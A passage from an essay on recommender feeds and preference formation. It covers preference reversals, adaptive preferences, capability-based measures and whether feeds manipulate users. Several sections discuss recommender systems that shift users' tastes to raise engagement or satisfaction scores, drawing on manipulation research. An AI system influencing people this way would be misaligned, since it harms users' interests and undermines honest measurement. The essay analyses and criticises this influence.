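On the constructed-preference view, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic developed, people often form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Nadia may therefore not have had a preference to alter until somebody asked her about it.

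Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They used pairs of bets like these:

- Bet P: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1
- Bet $: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50

Bet P offers better odds and bet $ a larger prize, but they are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose bet P when asked which they would rather play, yet the same people often name a higher price for bet $ when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced bet $ higher every time they had chosen bet P. People seem to start from the amount they could win when they set a price, and to focus more on the odds when they choose.

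The two questions yield opposite rankings, each fairly consistent, so the answers are not noisy measurements of one hidden ranking. If they were, errors would be equally common in both directions, and averaging many answers would recover that ranking. A platform faces the same difficulty when people choose one kind of video over another but give the second kind more stars. It has to decide whether to ask for choices or ratings before it can learn what people prefer.

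The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals came from careless or poorly paid participants. They repeated the experiment with real money and extra safeguards in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), and the reversals remained. Plott later argued that people have stable underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find them, a view called the discovered-preference hypothesis. If he is right, the answers people give after gaining experience would be more trustworthy than their first ones.

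Plott may well be right about ordinary goods that people buy every week. But his hypothesis is hard to apply to a feed, because the feed itself supplies most of the practice and feedback. If Nadia discovers what she likes by trying what is on offer, two feeds may lead her to different conclusions, and she will feel equally sure of either.

Even a neutral question can change what people do next. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993), Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein compared households asked whether they intended to buy a car with households that were not asked. A single question raised purchases over the next six months by roughly a third. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat every attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in that preference. They cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than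 when told how many die, although the figures are equivalent.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that when people compare two options, the order in which they see them affects their answer. A platform can randomize the order so that its effect averages out. It cannot do the same with the wording of a question, since every question has some wording, or with the months of viewing that came before it.

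New systems that ask users for their preferences have the same problem. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method in which a person chooses between two options, a model writes out what it would infer from the choice, and the person confirms or edits the statement. This should catch some bad inferences, such as that someone who watched one quarrel enjoys quarrels. But the statement also shows people a prediction about themselves, and if they accept it as readily as MovieLens users followed false predicted ratings, some of their confirmations will reflect the model's guess. Researchers could estimate how many by comparing these responses with those of people who described their reasons before seeing the model's statement.

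A platform might instead accept that questions shape preferences and try to shape them well. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that software agents should help people construct preferences, because someone shopping for an unfamiliar product often does not know enough to say what they want. None of the five leading models it tested exceeded 56% accuracy on its shopping benchmark, even after five rounds of conversation. The models could find suitable products but taught users too little about what to look for. A model that taught users more would presumably score higher, but it would also have more influence over what they ended up wanting.

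### Whether considered preferences stay put

Reflective preferences might avoid these effects. People who have thought carefully about what they want to watch have drawn on their experience, goals and values, so a displayed number or a familiar face should sway them less. Kanwal and Tran develop this idea by dividing preferences into four layers, from shallowest to deepest: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. They review evidence that the deeper layers last longer, though even values change with age and between generations.

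Repeated surveys of the same people also suggest that many attitudes are steadier than they look. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found that Americans' answers to single political questions were erratic, but averages over many questions on the same theme were much more stable, so a good deal of the apparent change was noise. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 survey items and concluded that adults' answers to most of them fluctuated around a settled level. However, both studies measured ordinary survey answers, and few respondents had deliberated first.

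People's answers often change a lot when they deliberate. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports an experiment in which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss five policy issues over a long weekend. Participants' opinions became much less polarized compared with a control group. The discussion may have revealed what they already believed, or the briefing papers and polite discussion with strangers may have given them new opinions. If their opinions were new, a weekend with different papers and participants would have led them to different ones.

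Reflection can also lead people to choose things they enjoy less. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students chose a poster to keep. Those who had to analyse their reasons first tended to choose a different type of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. People who analyse their reasons may focus on features that are easy to put into words and overlook features that matter more to them.

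Careful thought seems to make attitudes more durable. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992), in *Personality and Persuasion*, showed an advertisement to people who enjoy thinking hard and to people who do not. Both groups became more favourable to the product, but two days later the first group had kept more of the change. In a second experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard also resisted a later counter-argument better. The advertisement had only just created these durable attitudes, so durability is weak evidence that a preference is free of outside influence. If a feed changed someone's considered view, the change might be harder to reverse than a change in their clicks.

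People's steadiest preferences are also the least useful for ranking videos. A platform can't use how much Nadia values benevolence to decide whether to show her a documentary about bees or one about bridges. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* found that reviews of particular items predicted ratings better than general descriptions of a person's taste. A platform that wants accurate rankings will therefore tend to ask about particular things, and its own feed has already affected how familiar users are with them.

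Nobody can yet say with confidence how far months of a particular feed change people's considered preferences about content. The large field experiments on feeds mostly measured political attitudes, and none of them helped people reflect on what they wanted to watch or read at the start and again at the end. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a MovieLens experiment that is closer in subject. It randomizes which films people encounter and which of those the site recommends, and follows the same people over time, but its purpose is to explain what they choose to watch.

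A study that filled the gap would have to account for the effect of its own questions. An hour of reflecting on their viewing might change what people watch more than six months with a different feed would, so some participants in each group should give their considered views only at the end. Others could reflect twice, a week apart, before the feeds diverge, to show how much considered answers vary when the feed has had hardly any time to affect them. If the considered answers of people given different feeds later differed by more than that variation, in the direction of what each feed had shown them, reflection would not have kept their preferences independent of the feed.

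## When satisfaction comes from wanting less: adaptive preferences

Nadia came to like quarrel videos because her feed kept showing them. A feed's score can also rise because users stop wanting what it leaves out. Users who don't miss anything are easy to satisfy, and they will report in surveys that they are satisfied. Philosophers and economists worried about this kind of satisfaction long before feeds existed, because economists had often judged people's well-being by whether they got what they wanted.

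### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and declares that they are sour anyway. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), used the fable to criticize utilitarianism, here meaning the theory that the best choice is the one that most satisfies people's wants. On that theory, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm, because it does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it could not get them, so its indifference is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach.

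Elster calls a preference adaptive when it forms because a person's wants adjust to the options available. The essay became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In a preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton notes that the fable does not quite fit, because the fox has a false belief about how the grapes taste. A fox that simply stopped wanting the grapes would be making no mistake, and its preference would be purely adaptive.

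Elster says this adjustment happens "behind my back". Wanting what one cannot have is painful, and a drive to reduce the pain weakens the want without the person deciding anything. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people notice that they are frustrated, understand why, and act on a second-order preference to reshape their wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Planners usually learn to value what is available, while adaptation devalues what is unavailable, often more than necessary. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage might cultivate his wife's good points through character planning, whereas adaptation might lead him to dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down.

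A preference can also change through learning, which is different from getting used to something. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city reluctantly and comes to prefer it. If he prefers it because he learned what city life is like, moving back to the farm should not by itself undo the preference. But if he merely got used to the city, he will probably get used to the farm again once he returns, and prefer that. Elster treats reversibility as a clue, not proof, since addictions can also be hard to reverse.

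Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that "behind my back" has to mean more than "unconsciously". People don't consciously decide to feel hungry, yet hunger doesn't threaten their autonomy. Colburn proposes that an adaptive preference has a covert explanation, meaning one that would no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. The fox cannot tell itself "I think these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and still think they are sour for that reason.

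### Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust satisfaction

Economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person chooses. In the 1985 lectures *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen argues that none of these adequately measures how well someone lives. The three meanings correspond fairly closely to the targets a feed can be optimized for, since satisfaction surveys measure something like pleasure, stated preferences express desires, and engagement consists of choices.

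Sen argues that pleasure, desire and choice are all imperfect measures of how well a person is doing. A person who is poor, overworked and ill may be content because of religion or propaganda. The contentment is real and worth something, but it does not mean that the person is doing well. People without hope may not let themselves want much, so a weak desire for something need not mean that they place little value on it. People also make choices for reasons other than their own good, such as helping a great-aunt.

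Sen also separates two uses of utility that are easy to confuse. One can use a person's preferences to rank things, or one can measure how much satisfaction the person gets. Suppose a platform replaces a varied feed with a narrow one between January and June, and a user would rate the two feeds like this:

| | Varied feed | Narrow feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating in January | 6 | 4 |
| Her rating in June | 9 | 7 |

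She rates the varied feed 6 in January and the narrow feed 7 in June, so her reported satisfaction rises. Yet at either date she would rate the varied feed two points higher than the narrow one. When Nadia came to prefer quarrels to documentaries, we had to ask whether to count her old ratings or her new ones. In this case the change made the feed worse by both the old and new ratings, and reported satisfaction still rises because she has become easier to please.

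Martha Nussbaum describes a case with much higher stakes in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government, demanding water, electricity and a health visitor. Their wants may have changed, or they may always have wanted clean water and only then learned that they could ask for it. Either way, their earlier lack of complaint was no evidence that they were well.

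Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. "Subjective welfarism" counts all existing preferences equally, so it gives no grounds for criticizing an injustice that its victims accept. "Platonism" ignores what people want and relies on an independent argument about what is good. Nussbaum finds this too dismissive of experience, including that of the women, who were glad of the changes and would not have gone back.

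The women's discontent rose as their lives improved, so a satisfaction survey would have counted against the programme. Elster discusses similar cases. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances were better. The Industrial Revolution may likewise have raised people's hopes faster than their incomes. If it did, a utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to recommend the earlier society. Elster thinks this is the wrong answer because people had gained autonomy. A platform that widens a narrow feed could run into the same problem. Its users might discover things they want more of, rate the feed lower for not supplying enough of them, and so lead the platform to narrow it again.

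Nussbaum's argument concerns the basic principles of a constitution, and she allows that preferences may be a useful guide elsewhere. Lacking long articles in a feed is also much less serious than lacking clean water in a village. The part of her critique that applies to feeds is about measurement, since satisfaction can rise either because life improved or because expectations fell.

### From a narrower feed to a better score

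Applied to a feed that a platform ranks or tunes by satisfaction surveys, the critique becomes an argument in four steps.

1. The feed narrows what a user meets.
2. The user's wants adjust to what they meet.
3. The user reports more satisfaction as a result.
4. The platform counts the higher rating as a success.

The research on MovieLens suggested that feeds do not always narrow, so the first step of the argument, that a feed narrows, may be true of some feeds and not others. A platform can use its own records to check whether its feed does.

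The second step has less direct support. The experiments on repeated exposure measured how people respond to what they see, not whether they lose interest in what has disappeared. Scarcity can also make a thing more attractive. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive, as when someone prefers London when living in Paris and Paris when living in London. The feed user also differs from the fox, who sees the grapes and suffers from not having them. Someone whose feed drops long articles may never notice, and so have no frustration to relieve. That person's interest fades from lack of contact, so the case is closer to that of the women in Andhra Pradesh, who knew no other way of living, than to the fable.

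The third step requires expectations to fall by more than the feed gets worse. In the table above, the narrow feed starts two points behind. If the user's rating of it had risen by only one point, the platform would have seen her ratings fall from 6 to 5 in June. Boredom could push them down further. The large field experiments on feeds did not test for this kind of adaptation, so nobody knows how often satisfaction rises this way.

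The fourth step needs no evidence about users, because a survey average contains only the ratings. But it makes the adaptation more useful to the platform than Elster's account would suggest. Elster doubts that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content with little. Contentment benefits the rulers, but it arises because their subjects find frustration painful. A platform that keeps whichever ranking gets the best ratings over several months can unintentionally add a second cause of contentment, since a ranking may get those ratings by lowering expectations. The platform's benefit then helps explain why its users want less.

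### Three users with the same answers

Suppose Marta, Tom and Ines all enjoyed long articles in January and have no interest in them by June.

| | Marta | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Long articles stopped appearing in her feed | He read a dozen and found them dull | She decided to give them up and keep her evenings for novels |
| Satisfaction in June, out of 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Would you like more long articles? | No | No | No |
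| Is anything missing from your feed? | No | No | No |
| If long articles came back | She would probably start reading them again | He would scroll past | She might read them and wish she hadn't |

Marta's preferences have adapted, Tom has learned something and Ines has planned her character. To serve them well, a platform would try showing Marta long articles again and keep the other two's recommendations as they are. All three answer honestly, but their answers give the platform no reason to treat them differently. Elster argues more generally that satisfaction from resignation may look the same on any measure of pleasure as satisfaction from wants that are a person's own.

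Asking people for their reasons would be of limited help. Marta might sincerely give the same reason as Tom, that long articles are dull. If Colburn is right, she could not give the true explanation and still hold the preference on the same basis. This problem is separate from that of unstable survey answers, since Marta might give the same answer every week for a year.

Other evidence can separate the three. The platform's records show that Tom opened a dozen long articles and that Marta had none to open. Showing long articles again would distinguish Marta from Tom but not from Ines, since Marta and Ines might both click. Ines can explain her decision if asked, and she may have changed a setting when she made it. Tom's case is also uncertain, because the feed selected his dozen articles and may have selected badly. A platform would need its records, a trial and a conversation to tell three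 people apart, and a method that works for millions of users would have to rely on cruder evidence.

The three users also show why we need a theory to infer that a satisfied user is better off. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck 2026) argues that recommender research mostly makes this inference without one. Researchers usually say that a system estimates what users prefer and then recommends items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a moral justification, which treats preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare. They argue that researchers in the field have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and so cannot say which preferences matter for welfare. In their view, the field relies instead on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

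In June, Marta, Tom and Ines make the same choices and state the same preferences, but Marta may be worse off than she was in January. A researcher who says that the feed serves all three equally well assumes that only their present satisfaction matters. The word "satisfaction" is also ambiguous. Survey respondents report how satisfied they feel, but *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a paper on preference utilitarianism, defines a preference as satisfied when what the person prefers is the case, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything.

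Economics may still offer part of the solution. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) urge their field to adopt the methods of welfare economics, which studies how to allocate limited resources for the greatest social benefit. Those methods can show how to trade one user's welfare against another's, but they will not help with Marta if we measure her welfare by the rating she gives in June.

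### Making the best of what there is

Adapting to one's options can be sensible. Most people find their work, friends and homes among those within reach and come to prefer them to others they might have had. A runner who injures a knee and grows to love swimming has an adaptive preference, and nobody would want to correct it. Philosophers who defend such preferences suggest that if a person considers the new preference and is glad of it, it is as good a guide to action as any other. Marta might likewise learn how she lost interest in long articles and not mind.

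This is a good defence of Marta but a weaker one of the score. Diners in a bad canteen are sensible to make the best of it, and they may grow fond of the soup, but the manager cannot use their fondness to show that the food is as good as it was before the cook left. The runner's case is also different because no one can easily remove the limits imposed by the knee, while a platform could restore long articles in an afternoon.

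Calling someone's preference adaptive can also insult them, because it suggests that they do not know their own mind. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan made this complaint about Western discussions of women in traditional communities. The women she describes, who live in partial seclusion in Old Delhi, see both the costs and the benefits of veiling and strike a bargain within narrow limits, rather than being duped by their culture.

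Serene Khader shares the worry but keeps the concept. According to Ingrid Robeyns in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that arose in conditions unfavourable to such flourishing, and that we think the person would not have formed in better conditions. Khader also lists three mistakes that outsiders make: attributing to psychology what is really a constraint, overlooking a trade-off between two good things, and failing to recognize flourishing in an unfamiliar culture.

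Each of these mistakes is easy to make about a feed. Marta may skip long articles because she reads on her phone between shifts, or because she prefers to spend the time on messages from her sister. Or the researcher may be judging her by a personal belief that long articles are good for people. Hardly any taste in a feed would count as adaptive by Khader's definition, since people can flourish without long articles. Elster's definition covers more, because it concerns only how the want arose, and it does not favour serious content. A user who lost interest in comic sketches after months of seeing only lectures would be in the same position as Marta.

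Robeyns also warns against assuming that adaptation is everywhere. In British data, Tania Burchardt found that past disadvantage strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But David Clark, reviewing the evidence in development studies, found only limited support for the idea that poor people adapt. If adaptation is rare even in severe deprivation, a platform should not presume it in a satisfied user. The platform can doubt that a rating proves the feed improved without presuming adaptation, and it can still take Marta's word about what she wants today.

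Feed users can also leave, which the women in Andhra Pradesh could not easily do. Elster gives this objection some support, arguing that if people want to do something, and know they are free to do it and free not to, then necessity has not shaped the want. Marta can subscribe to a magazine, and most people get only part of what they read and watch from any one feed. Adaptation should therefore be weakest for things that are easy to find elsewhere, and stronger for things people find mainly through a feed, such as the work of little-known musicians.

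The freedom to leave a platform protects people only if they know what they would gain by leaving. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first measured people's preferences and then had them make choices with the help of different algorithms. Participants were willing to pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they could gain. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, add that leaving a large platform means losing contact with the people on it. Users whose preferences have adapted to a platform have the least reason to leave, because they don't feel that anything is missing.

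Departures can even raise the average rating. Suppose 70 of 100 users rate a feed 7 and the other 30, who want long articles, rate it 4, for an average of 6.1. If those 30 leave, the average rises to 7.0, although nobody has become more satisfied. A platform that treats few departures and high ratings together as proof of success should at least survey the people who left.

### Measuring what users could have

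Sen proposes looking instead at what people are able to do and be. He calls the states and activities that make up a life "functionings", and the ability to achieve them "capabilities". Having more goods is not enough, because one poor person may eat more than another and still be worse nourished due to a parasite or a faster metabolism. Nussbaum makes capability the political goal and leaves people to decide whether to use it. For example, someone who is fasting eats no more than someone who is starving, but has the capability to eat.

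Sgarro and Ramachandran propose capabilities as a standard for digital platforms. They argue that satisfaction surveys share the faults of engagement, since a person who has adapted to poor eyesight or a bad connection may report the same well-being as someone without those disadvantages. Their proposal has one clear advantage over a preference score, which is that a platform cannot raise a measure of what users could have by getting them to want less.

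The easiest thing to measure is variety. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of different kinds of item in a feed, the effective number of kinds is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A feed divided equally among five kinds has N = 5. If one kind takes up 90% and the other four 2.5% each, N is about 1.2. But N measures what a feed contains, not what its user could get from it. Ines has a narrow feed because she asked for one, and a platform that raised her N would override her decision.

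A measure closer to capability would be how easily users could get something else if they came to want it. Researchers could recruit a random sample of users, ask them to try to bring long articles back using the feed's own controls, and count how many posts go by before long articles make up a tenth of the feed. A month later, they would check whether the feed had drifted back. Rystrøm's study of Amazon estimated something similar from ratings, but only for readers whose preferences had already changed. This trial would also include people like Marta, who have not tried to change anything.

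The trial should use real people and their own phones because, as with food in Sen's argument, the same settings menu is less useful to someone who reads slowly, has poor eyesight or does not speak the language well. Researchers would also have to find out how many users know the controls exist, since Elster's test requires people to know that they are free to do otherwise. Without this check, a platform could score well by adding controls to a page that nobody opens.

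Someone must also decide which options to test. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is meant for constitutions and cannot settle whether a feed should offer long articles or comic sketches. Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to deliberate about what matters in online public spaces. But Robeyns points out that adaptation can affect this stage too, because people with low expectations may leave off the list whatever they have stopped hoping for. Adaptation can also affect whether people use an option. If the controls work and Marta never touches them, a capability measure counts that as her free choice, though it may be a result of adaptation.

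Such a measure also cannot rank posts. Even if the platform knew that Marta could get long articles within fifty posts, it would still need some estimate of what she likes to decide what to show her next. The measure could help check that estimate. Suppose satisfaction rises from 6 to 8 while the number of posts it takes to bring back long articles grows from 50 to 2,000. The platform should not count the higher rating as an improvement until it has shown some of its users long articles again and asked them to compare the two feeds.

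## Whether recommenders differ from editors, teachers and friends

Marta lost interest in long articles because her feed stopped showing them. If she had read a newspaper instead, its editor might have dropped the weekend magazine, with the same result. Few people would conclude that newspapers should stop trying to please their readers, so it is fair to ask why feeds should be any different. The objection can be set out as an argument:

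1. Anyone who selects content for other people shapes what they come to like.
2. Nobody can avoid this, because every way of selecting content affects taste.
3. We treat tastes that editors, librarians, teachers and friends helped to form as people's own, and we think it reasonable to serve them.
4. A recommender does not differ from these people in any way that matters.

Therefore a taste that a recommender helped to form is also the user's own, and serving it is a reasonable target.

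Economists had a similar dispute about advertising. Galbraith, in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. Helping him find the goods would make sense. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying his passions only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that people learn nearly all their wants from the society around them, apart from food, shelter and sex. By this reasoning, a love of string quartets is as artificial as a taste for quarrel videos, but Hayek argued that wants are not unimportant just because they are learned.

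People also rely on recommendations to choose books, careers and partners. Following these recommendations partly makes them who they are, which is why Brown calls us all "recommended selves". Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, add that no plausible account of autonomy requires freedom from every outside influence. The objection is right that other people shape our tastes and that the tastes are still ours.

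### No arrangement is neutral

The best-known argument that some influence is unavoidable is in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. In their example, the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random, try to make them obese, or give them what they would choose on their own. If the order largely determines what people take, there may be no fact about what they would choose without it, so the last policy may be impossible to follow, even though it sounds the most respectful.

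Pension plans show how large such effects can be. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) cites a study in which initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employees joined automatically unless they opted out. An employer could instead require everyone to choose, but that also affects enrolment, producing more than an opt-in plan and less than an opt-out plan.

Feeds have no neutral order either. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and a random one favours the most common kinds of content on the platform. Researchers may still use a random feed as a baseline, but its users' tastes will change too.

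A ban on influence would also rule out some useful systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that learns which order of maths exercises teaches pupils most. The program has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. The paper adds that someone might ask a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

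### From unavoidable to acceptable

The objection that all selection has effects does not establish that these effects are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a counterexample. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, and the crowding does not excuse this as it would an accidental bump.

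A defender of feeds could answer that Jones meant to do it, whereas nobody at the platform set out to make Nadia fond of quarrels. But suppose another passenger hurries through the same car carrying a ladder and never looks around. Although he has no rival in mind and could not have avoided all contact, he is still responsible for hitting the people he could have avoided by looking.

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that since a cafeteria director must put the food in some order, she should choose one that is good for her customers. A director who chose an order that made people obese could not defend herself by pointing out that every order affects what people eat.

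The objection is also wrong about how we treat human influence. We accept that a maths teacher changes what pupils enjoy, but we do not judge the teacher only by how much pupils enjoy the lessons. If a teacher replaced algebra with quiz shows and the class's average rating of the lessons rose from 6 to 8, parents would want to see the exam results. So even if a recommender were like a teacher, its users' ratings would not be enough to show it was doing well.

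### Five proposed differences

Critics of recommenders usually reply that these systems differ from human curators in some important way. The table compares a good tutor, a tabloid editor, an advertiser and a feed that ranks by engagement on five proposed differences.

| | Tutor | Tabloid editor | Advertiser | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to each person | Yes | No | Often | Yes |
| Uses responses to choose what comes next | Yes | Roughly, through sales | Yes | Yes |
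| Can reach millions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves people unsure why they were shown something | Sometimes | Often | Often | Usually |
| Has a goal indifferent to whether people change for the better | No | Largely | Largely | Largely |

An editor prints one front page for everybody, while a recommender picks videos for each user. Tutors also adjust to the individual, and we count that in their favour. But personalization does make a bad influence harder to notice. When a newspaper fills up with quarrels, its readers can complain to each other and its rivals can mock it, but hardly anyone besides the user sees a personalized feed.

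**The closed loop.** A feed that responds to Nadia's behaviour and a tutor who marks one exercise before setting the next both work in a loop. The tutor checks the pupil's answers against arithmetic, which teaching cannot change, so a pupil who grew fond of wrong answers would get lower marks. The feed checks its selections against Nadia's engagement, which its earlier selections helped to change, so her tastes can drift. The feed is closer to Galbraith's man, whose efforts to satisfy his demons stir them up. People can work this way too, such as a comedian who keeps only the jokes that get laughs.

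Recommenders can reach far more people than a teacher does. Suppose one person in a thousand acquires a taste they later regret. A teacher who has 30 new pupils a year for 30 years teaches 900 people, so we would expect just under one regretted taste. For a platform with a billion users, we would expect a million. This scale makes the platform's influence more important but not different in kind, and popular newspapers have long reached millions. But a platform can also compare large groups of users on different feeds, so it has less excuse than a teacher for not knowing its effects.

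**Opacity.** Brown points out that a recommendation is more useful when it comes with a reason. If your partner asks whether to take a new job, telling her "you'd make a great manager" gives her something to weigh that "you should" does not. Brown's invented character Farah, a progressive Muslim, gets no reason when her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives, though the recommender may have picked the posts because of where she lives.

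Human curators can be opaque too. Editors rarely explain why they ran one story and not another, and a friend may be sure you will love a film without knowing why. Better explanations would have helped Farah, but they would not fix a preference score. Nadia could read an accurate explanation that her feed shows her quarrels because she finished nine of the last ten, and still not know whether she should be glad to have a taste for them.

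The tutor wants the pupil to understand mathematics, and would have failed if the pupil came to love quiz shows instead, however happy the pupil was. An advertiser wants people to become more likely to buy the product, but a sale counts the same whether or not the buyer is better off. A feed's goal can depend even less on how people change. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a cooking feed and a gardening feed earned nearly the same score while leaving the user with almost opposite tastes.

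This difference matters most for the central argument. It separates the tutor from the advertiser and the feed, not people from machines, and a teacher whose pay depended entirely on pupils' ratings would be grouped with the feed. Most human curators also have other standards, such as professional pride or fear of what colleagues will think, while a ranking formula has only the standards that somebody builds into it.

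Platforms do build some judgments about content into their feeds. Brown quotes a simplified formula that subtracts points for posts likely to be clickbait, low-quality news or the work of fake accounts. With these deductions, the ranking depends partly on the quality of the content and not only on predictions of what the user will do.

### Whether feeds manipulate

One might instead say that feeds manipulate people and good teachers do not. This would answer the objection because it condemns only some kinds of influence. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

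In the influential paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Brown describes one of their examples, a leaked strategy document in which Facebook said it could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Advertisers could use that information to reach them when they felt most insecure. By contrast, a friend who says "watch this, it's hilarious" is not hiding anything.

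Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes some familiar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty, yet we still call these tactics manipulative. An app can also manipulate users openly by warning them that they are about to lose a 200-day streak. They may understand what the warning is for and open the app anyway.

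Other accounts therefore drop the requirement that manipulation be hidden. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This can happen openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also argues that manipulation is sometimes overt, and describes it as always careless. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines manipulation as pursuing a goal by influencing someone, without choosing the means in order to reveal reasons to that person. The passenger with the ladder is careless in a similar way.

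Klenk's view suits recommenders because it does not require them to have human intentions. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes studying "non-accidental" influence, so that one account can cover individuals, groups and algorithms. An engagement-ranked feed shows Nadia a quarrel because it predicts she will watch, whether or not she has good reason to. But the definition may be too broad. A disc jockey who plays a song to fill the dance floor isn't trying to reveal reasons either, unless the pleasure of dancing counts as one.

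Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four criteria that a definition for AI systems might use, but do not settle on a single definition. Each criterion gives a different view of Nadia's case.

Nadia's feed has an *incentive*, in much the same sense as in Krueger and colleagues' work, if her new taste makes her watch more. *Intent* requires the system to behave as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective, but it doesn't require a mind. A long-horizon recommender might meet this condition, while a myopic one that merely drifted into showing her quarrels would not, at least with respect to her later tastes. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Nadia knows that an algorithm picks her videos, but probably not that it has changed what she likes.

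*Harm* is the hardest to judge. On one definition the researchers discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. To apply this to Nadia, we would need to know what she would have watched without the recommender and whether that would have been better for her. The researchers warn that such judgments are value-laden, and that even the meaning of "without the recommender" can be disputed.

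They also suggest that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. The encyclopedia's example of a teenager nagging for a new phone suggests that this is too simple, because a parent who finally gives in has neither accepted the nagging nor been forced to buy the phone.

Showing that a feed manipulated someone would not settle whether the resulting preference should count. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her career options and her ability to reflect on her own life. The student may have good reason both to resent the trick and to value what she learned. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock likewise argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Conversely, a feed might give someone a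 taste they regret without exploiting any weakness or hiding anything. The argument against using preferences as targets therefore does not depend on showing that feeds manipulate people.

### Choosing between feeds

The cafeteria argument means that we cannot require a recommender to leave its users' tastes untouched, or dismiss a preference merely because a feed helped to form it. But if, as Hayek replied to Galbraith, a want can be important even though a producer created it, its importance must depend on something other than its origin. The fact that the producer now satisfies the want does not show that it is worth having.

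Thaler and Sunstein face the same problem when they ask how a planner should choose a starting point. If people's choices depend on the starting point, the planner cannot use those choices to select it. They suggest indirect methods for cases where the planner cannot measure welfare, such as adopting what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, or the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of.

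Suppose a platform randomly assigns 100 people to a feed of documentaries and 100 to a feed of quarrels. After six months, 80 people in each group prefer the feed they have. The same number of people want to leave each feed, and a majority vote within either group would favour the feed that group was given. If instead 80 people in the documentary group and 70 in the quarrel group preferred documentaries, the platform would have better grounds for choosing documentaries. Thaler and Sunstein think that following the majority can work when most people would make the same choice regardless of the starting point.

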